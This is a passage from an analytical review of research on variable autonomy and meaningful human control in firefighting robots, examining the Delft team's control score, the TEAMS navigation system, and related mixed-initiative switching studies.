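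The experiment also collected more direct evidence by asking participants after each task to rate, on a seven-point scale, how morally responsible they held themselves, and how responsible they held the robot, for bad outcomes such as losing victims. The 2025 paper and Verhagen's dissertation both print the questions in an appendix, but neither gives the average answers for each kind of explanation, which would show whether people who saw consequences also felt more responsible. Verhagen writes more cautiously in the dissertation's conclusion that the findings "suggest" both headline claims, but still states in the final takeaways that responsible teamwork requires robots to explain potential consequences.

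### Computing the control score

The team calculated meaningful human control from five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = min( min( min(*a*, *b*), min(*c*, *d*) ), *e* )

The nested minimums follow the steps of the cascade score, but the result is the lowest of the five. Several of the measures differ from those in the 2024 proposal.

| Measure | 2024 proposal | 2025 experiment |
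|---|---|---|
| *a*: operational control | The higher of the human's and the robot's ratings | A survey of the control that participants experienced |
| *b*: involvement | Expected supervision, combined with questions about the situation | Questions about the situation |
| *c*: understanding of the robot | Questions about its behaviour | Questions about its behaviour |
| *d*: interaction with the robot | Hit rate and share of interventions that were needed | Share of correct behaviour, based on the 4.2 threshold |
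| *e*: understanding of moral responsibility | An interview, combined with compliance with guidelines | Two survey questions |

The average score was 50.58% for the less autonomous robot and 46.90% for the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The kind of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.17), though the team had expected one. Verhagen and colleagues describe the scores as moderate, with room for improvement.

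Understanding of the robot determined the control score most often, because it was the lowest of the five measures in 39.46% of cases. The researchers tested it by pausing each task twice and asking four multiple-choice questions about the robot each time. Some were about when the robot would hand over a decision, but others were about which victim it had found in a particular office. The measure therefore partly tested memory, since an operator can forget that the injured man was in office 5 and still understand how the robot makes its choices.

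The measure of moral responsibility has a different problem. The team averaged the answers to the two survey questions, one about the participant's own responsibility and one about the robot's, and they do not mention reversing the answers about the robot first. If they didn't, someone who blamed the robot more would get a higher score for understanding their own responsibility.

The comparison between the robots depends most on how the score treats interventions. Two of the experts in 2024 had considered unnecessary interventions unimportant for meaningful human control, but the 2025 score counts them as errors. With the less autonomous robot, taking back any decision it had kept or returning any decision it had handed over counted as an error. A participant who never intervened would have scored 100% on this measure. This is awkward for a measure of control, especially since returning a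 decision rated 3.8 counted as an error even though people were on average comfortable with the robot making it.

With the more autonomous robot, a participant who never intervened would have lost points for every decision between 4.2 and 5.0 that the robot kept. Participants could miss a necessary intervention only with this robot, because the other one handed over every decision above 3.5. Interaction was the lowest measure in 18.92% of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1.37% with the less autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues do not discuss this asymmetry, but it means part of the gap of 3.68 percentage points may come from the scoring rules. The published figures do not show how much.

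One could reply that the less autonomous robot deserves the higher score because it leaves fewer sensitive decisions for the operator to catch. That is a good argument for its design, but that advantage follows from the choice of threshold and would exist even if the participants had behaved identically with both robots.

The scores also show a drawback of greater involvement. Experienced control, which includes time pressure and the difficulty of keeping an overview, was the lowest measure in 26.03% of cases with the less autonomous robot and 12.16% with the more autonomous one. The team attributes this to the extra mental effort, and reducing workload was one of the main reasons for making the robot autonomous. The team believes training would help but did not test this.

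### The participants and the threshold

The 72 participants came from the university and the researchers' personal contacts; 68 were between 18 and 34 years old, and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. Verhagen and colleagues say that the group was balanced by gender and varied in its attitudes to risk, technology and utilitarian ethics, and that testing people in person kept them more engaged than an online study would have. These are good reasons to trust the comparison between the groups, but they do not show that firefighters, who have training and experience of real fires, would overrule a robot as often as these participants did. Verhagen acknowledges that it is still unclear how such teams would work in practice, because the study used laypeople, simplified robots and single sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, and recommends repeating the tests with domain experts.

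The team also concedes that there is no ground truth for the 4.2 threshold. They defend it as based on people's judgments rather than chosen arbitrarily, and note that participants who saw consequences began taking back notably more decisions at about that point. They expect a different threshold would barely change the results, since they used it only to score correct behaviour. This is plausible for trust and agreement, which do not depend on the threshold. But the threshold defines which decisions people should have taken back, so the finding that they took back only 26.99% of those decisions depends entirely on it.

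## A robot that proposes where to go, and other research on variable autonomy

The robots in the simulated fires had no trouble navigating, but navigation is much of the difficulty for a physical robot in a smoke-filled building. In Chapter 7 of the dissertation, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman describe a system for this problem, TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), and compare it with remote driving.

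### How TEAMS works

Firefighters told the team that making navigation more autonomous was their biggest challenge and the improvement they most wanted. Computer vision mattered less to them because they can recognise objects themselves. They also preferred explicit human control to fully autonomous behaviour and asked for a system that would support their decisions and show its reasons.

In TEAMS, the robot builds a map with its laser scanner as it moves, and the operator clicks on the map to mark doors, victims and obstacles. A program then scores the spots around the robot as possible next destinations and offers the operator the best three. The operator picks one, the robot drives there by itself, and the process repeats.

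The score depends on how long the robot needs to reach a spot (2 to 14 seconds), how cluttered the path is, and how far the spot is from doors, victims and obstacles. The program uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to more than one category, so a travel time can be partly "low" and partly "medium". It then applies 22 rules based on the discussions with firefighters. Under one rule, a spot is very attractive if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to both a door and a victim.

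Suppose a spot scores 0.8 for being quick to reach, 0.6 for being close to a door, and 0.9 for being close to a victim. In controllers of this type, a rule with all three conditions would usually apply with a strength of 0.6, the lowest of the scores. The program combines the results of all the rules into an attraction value between 0 and 1. The screen shows these values on the map, highlights the three best and three worst destinations, and compares them in a chart. Operators can hide some of this information.

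The operator makes the final decision on every move, but can only choose among three options. This matters morally because the rules behind those options contain priorities. A domain expert who reviewed the system pointed out that a crew may sometimes want to map the building before attending to victims, which would require different rules. Choosing which to do first is morally sensitive by the team's own definition, and the ranking in TEAMS partly determines that choice before the operator sees the options.

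### Four drivers, 26 viewers and one expert

The team tested TEAMS on a small wheeled robot in an arena with boxes as walls, books as obstacles and six waste bins with sad faces as victims. They blurred the camera image to imitate smoke. Four people without firefighting expertise used both TEAMS and remote driving for up to 15 minutes each, facing away from the arena. Hardware problems ruled out a larger trial, so another 26 non-experts watched screen recordings of the two systems and rated them.

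| Measure | Remote driving | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| **In person, 4 people (median and range)** | | |
| Crashes | 3 (1–9) | 0.5 (0–3) |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% (50–100%) | 37.5% (25–100%) |
| Victims found | 75% (50–100%) | 33% (17–100%) |
| **Videos, 26 people (mean)** | | |
| Operator's workload, 0 to 100 | 38.56 | 49.58 |
| Operator's situation awareness | 22.42 | 19.31 |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 64.62 | 47.02 |
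| Trust in the robot's performance, 0 to 7 | 5.82 | 5.54 |

All four participants found the joystick hard to control and said that TEAMS gave them more and easier control. Yet the median result with TEAMS was two of the six victims, compared with four or five with remote driving. One participant complained that with TEAMS "you can only take small steps". TEAMS had fewer crashes, which counts in its favour, although a robot that covers less ground also has fewer opportunities to crash. Verhagen treats these numbers as descriptive only, which is right given the four participants and such wide ranges.

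The joystick was also a weak baseline. Each press produced a short movement of fixed length, further presses queued behind it, and the team left the default settings unchanged. Some of the enthusiasm for TEAMS may therefore have come from not having to use that joystick.

The viewers' ratings contradicted nearly all of the team's predictions. They rated TEAMS significantly worse on workload, situation awareness and usability, and the difference in trust was not significant. Verhagen reports that they also preferred remote driving, by an average of 1.31 on a scale from −3 to +3. The chapter defines positive scores as a preference for TEAMS, so either the sign or the definition is wrong. The viewers' comments support Verhagen's reading, since 16 of the 26 described remote driving as easier and more intuitive.

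Verhagen attributes the conflict to viewers not experiencing how hard it is to steer the robot. One viewer remarked that the person in the video made remote driving "seem a lot easier". Verhagen concludes that videos judged by non-experts are a poor substitute for real interaction when studying human-robot teamwork.

That probably explains part of it, but the two groups also received different information. The four drivers first watched a ten-minute explanation of TEAMS, and the chapter doesn't mention one for the viewers. The viewers' videos both showed someone mapping half of the arena at 1.6 times normal speed, but the TEAMS video lasted 5 minutes 16 seconds and the other 3 minutes 8 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes and five minutes at normal speed. The viewers therefore saw TEAMS take longer, and the drivers' own results suggest that it was slower.

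The team also did not compare the groups on the same measure. The drivers filled in the same questionnaires, but the researchers used their answers as prompts for interviews, and the chapter does not report the scores. The conflicting findings therefore come from interviews with four drivers and 26 other people's ratings of a video.

The domain expert, who had driven firefighting robots remotely, watched the same videos and agreed with the drivers. He thought TEAMS would reduce workload and make the task more efficient, and he liked that the operator, rather than computer vision, identified victims and doors. He suggested giving navigation and object recognition to separate operators. His experience makes his opinion on workload valuable, but he is one person, and the drivers' results do not support his view on efficiency.

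More practice might change those results. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), 20 people trained for 20 to 25 minutes on a simulated search robot and had to pass an obstacle course before the trials began. They were still improving after five trials and about 75 minutes. Most of the TEAMS drivers said it took more practice than the joystick, so results from a single 15-minute session probably underestimate what an experienced operator could do with it.

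The team submitted the study to a human-robot interaction conference in 2025. It appears not to have been published by December 2026, so the dissertation is the only account of it.

### A fixed division of work

TEAMS does not use variable autonomy. The operator always identifies objects and chooses the destination, and the robot always ranks the options and drives. TEAMS does not predict moral sensitivity, and a victim on the map changes the scores but not who decides. The chapter argues that a design can partly achieve meaningful human control by keeping people responsible for identifying objects and choosing the destination.

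*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) covers robots that can both move around and handle objects. It distinguishes systems whose level of autonomy changes during a task from systems in which human and robot share the work throughout. Most of the research reviewed was on the second kind. TEAMS also fits that description, with the human giving high-level instructions.

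The domain expert expected that the three proposed destinations would not always be enough, so his main suggestion was an option to take full manual control now and then. This would move TEAMS into the other group, because the operator would change the robot's level of autonomy during the mission, although still not for moral reasons in particular.

Operators who can take over from a robot may also stop using its autonomy. Verhagen describes an earlier field study in which operators could give a semi-autonomous robot short spoken commands or take over completely. They used the commands only briefly before switching to remote driving. The researchers suspected that operators did not trust the robot because its behaviour was not transparent enough. This concern about transparency is a reason for the explanations in TEAMS, though two of the four drivers said they hardly used the chart.

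### Does variable autonomy guarantee human control?

In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) make the strongest claim for variable autonomy, arguing that it ensures meaningful human control by satisfying accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability means that someone can answer for an action afterwards, which requires a way to trace the action to that person. Responsibility means that people must design and use the system in ways that prevent harm. Transparency helps the operator judge when to trust the machine and investigators reconstruct what happened.

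Methnani and colleagues connect these values to the design process. Anyone who builds a robot with adjustable autonomy has to specify which functions can pass between human and robot, in what circumstances, and what the operator knows and can do. They say that meaningful human control requires exactly these considerations. They also stress that a human presence alone is not enough, a point also made in the 2023 military chapter.

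Designers of variable autonomy have to face the right questions, as the argument shows, but they may still answer them badly. For example, a fire service could specify exactly when the operator may take over but leave too little time to do so. In their 2024 paper, Verhagen and colleagues accepted that variable autonomy can ensure control but wanted measurements to verify whether it does. In their later experiment, people who could take back sensitive decisions at any time mostly left them with the robot, which is a reason for caution.

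### When human and robot both want to steer

Most experiments on switching have concerned performance rather than morality. An influential series comes from Manolis Chiou, Rustam Stolkin and others at the University of Birmingham. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), the operator either drove a robot with a joypad or clicked on a map and let the robot drive there alone. In one version only the operator could switch between these modes, and in the mixed-initiative version the software could too.

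The software's reason for switching was slow progress. It compared the robot's speed with the speed recommended by a route planner that ignored obstacles missing from the map, and smoothed the difference so that a brief hesitation would not count:

*E* (new) = 0.06 × (*recommended speed* − *actual speed*) + 0.94 × *E* (previous)

In the first version, the software switched modes when *E* exceeded 0.07 metres per second. If *E* starts at zero and the difference stays at its maximum of 0.1, the software switches at the 20th reading. The researchers had chosen these numbers to match when people had switched in an earlier experiment, but in a pilot the software still switched far too often. They replaced the fixed limit with fuzzy rules and programmed the software not to switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably getting out of a tight space.

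In the first test, which was in simulation, sixteen people finished in 374.2 seconds on average with mixed initiative, compared with 418.5 seconds when only they could switch. They also reported less workload with mixed initiative. But the slower times came from an experiment the same people had done seven months earlier, so they may have improved with practice. The software also initiated only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per trial.

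A test with a physical robot avoided this problem by varying the order. Twelve people searched part of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims (a meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one). They also had to mark their finds on a floor plan.

| Average per trial | Remote driving only | Operator can switch | Operator and software can switch |
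|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the route | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | none | 9.08 | 15.08 |

Letting the operator switch modes was significantly faster than remote driving alone. Mixed initiative was not significantly faster or slower than either. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to what they call conflict for control. For example, an operator drove up to a hazard sign to read it, the software treated the detour as poor performance and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator switched back. Some participants found the software intrusive.

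Trials in which the software switched more often also took longer (r = 0.681). A conflict could explain this, but slower operators may equally have triggered more switches. The participants' comments and the higher number of switches make a conflict likely, but they don't show how much time it added.

In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict by giving the software information about the operator. A webcam tracked whether the operator was facing the screen, and another program estimated where the operator was trying to go. If the operator seemed to be exploring, the software left them in control. In a simulation with 13 people, there were an average of 4.77 conflicts per trial, compared with 9.92 under the older system. Collisions fell from 1.23 to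 0.23. The paper prints a p-value of 0.23 for the collisions, but the reported test statistic corresponds to 0.023, so the drop is statistically significant.

These conflicts also complicate the claim that variable autonomy ensures accountability. A log can record who was in control when a collision happened, but if control had switched several times in the few seconds before, the log does not show that the operator could have prevented the collision.

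### Research from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not settled who should start a switch. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared switching by the robot with switching by the operator in a simulated office. The work was more efficient and less demanding when the robot switched, but operators had poorer situation awareness than when they switched themselves.

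The Delft team faces a difficult trade-off here. Knowing what is going on is one of the five parts of their control score, and the lowest part determines the result. A smoother handover could therefore leave people with less meaningful control if it made them less aware of the situation. The Delft robot describes the situation whenever it hands over a decision, which might help, but the team has not compared this design with one in which only the operator can start a change.

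*Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, from 2026, presents a planner that lets operators change a robot's objectives in ordinary language while the robot is working. That could remove the three-destination limit that bothered TEAMS users, although it would not determine which decisions the robot should leave to a person. A review from the same year, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, concludes that more autonomy can help or hurt, depending on how people and machines share control, how smoothly responsibility shifts between them, and whether the human stays aware of the work.

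*Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (2025), by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, draws on interviews with Thai firefighters and on field trials. Many firefighters preferred to get information from a dedicated drone pilot rather than directly from an autonomous drone. They did not fully trust the automation, and audio messages added to information overload. One said, "I'd rather get a direct call from a human operator." Boonyard and colleagues add that automated systems often fail to signal clearly when a person should take over.

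This short position paper gives no figures for how many firefighters held each view, and a drone that reports on a fire has a different job from a robot that searches a building. Still, the preference fits the Delft design, which already has an operator between the robot and the crew. The preference is less encouraging for the robot's explanations, because the operator has to read and interpret everything the robot communicates. The TEAMS expert's proposal would split that work between two operators, but it would require another firefighter.

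### A moral reason to switch

The Delft work adds moral sensitivity as a trigger for handing over control. The Birmingham software reacts to slow progress, so it would not involve anyone if a robot drove past a victim at the recommended speed. The Delft robots in the simulated fires handed over morally sensitive decisions even when the mission was going smoothly. They also left the final say to the operator, which should make a prolonged struggle for control less likely than with the Birmingham software, which could repeatedly override the driver.

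The team has tested this kind of switching only in simulation, and its physical robot has no moral trigger. Adding one would take more than installing the formulas, which require data on whether there are victims, how fast the smoke is spreading and where the fire started. The simulation software could supply those facts, but in TEAMS the operator has to find the victims on a blurred camera image and mark them by hand. If the operator overlooks a victim, a robot that relies on those marks could underestimate the moral sensitivity of the next decision and make it without warning the operator.
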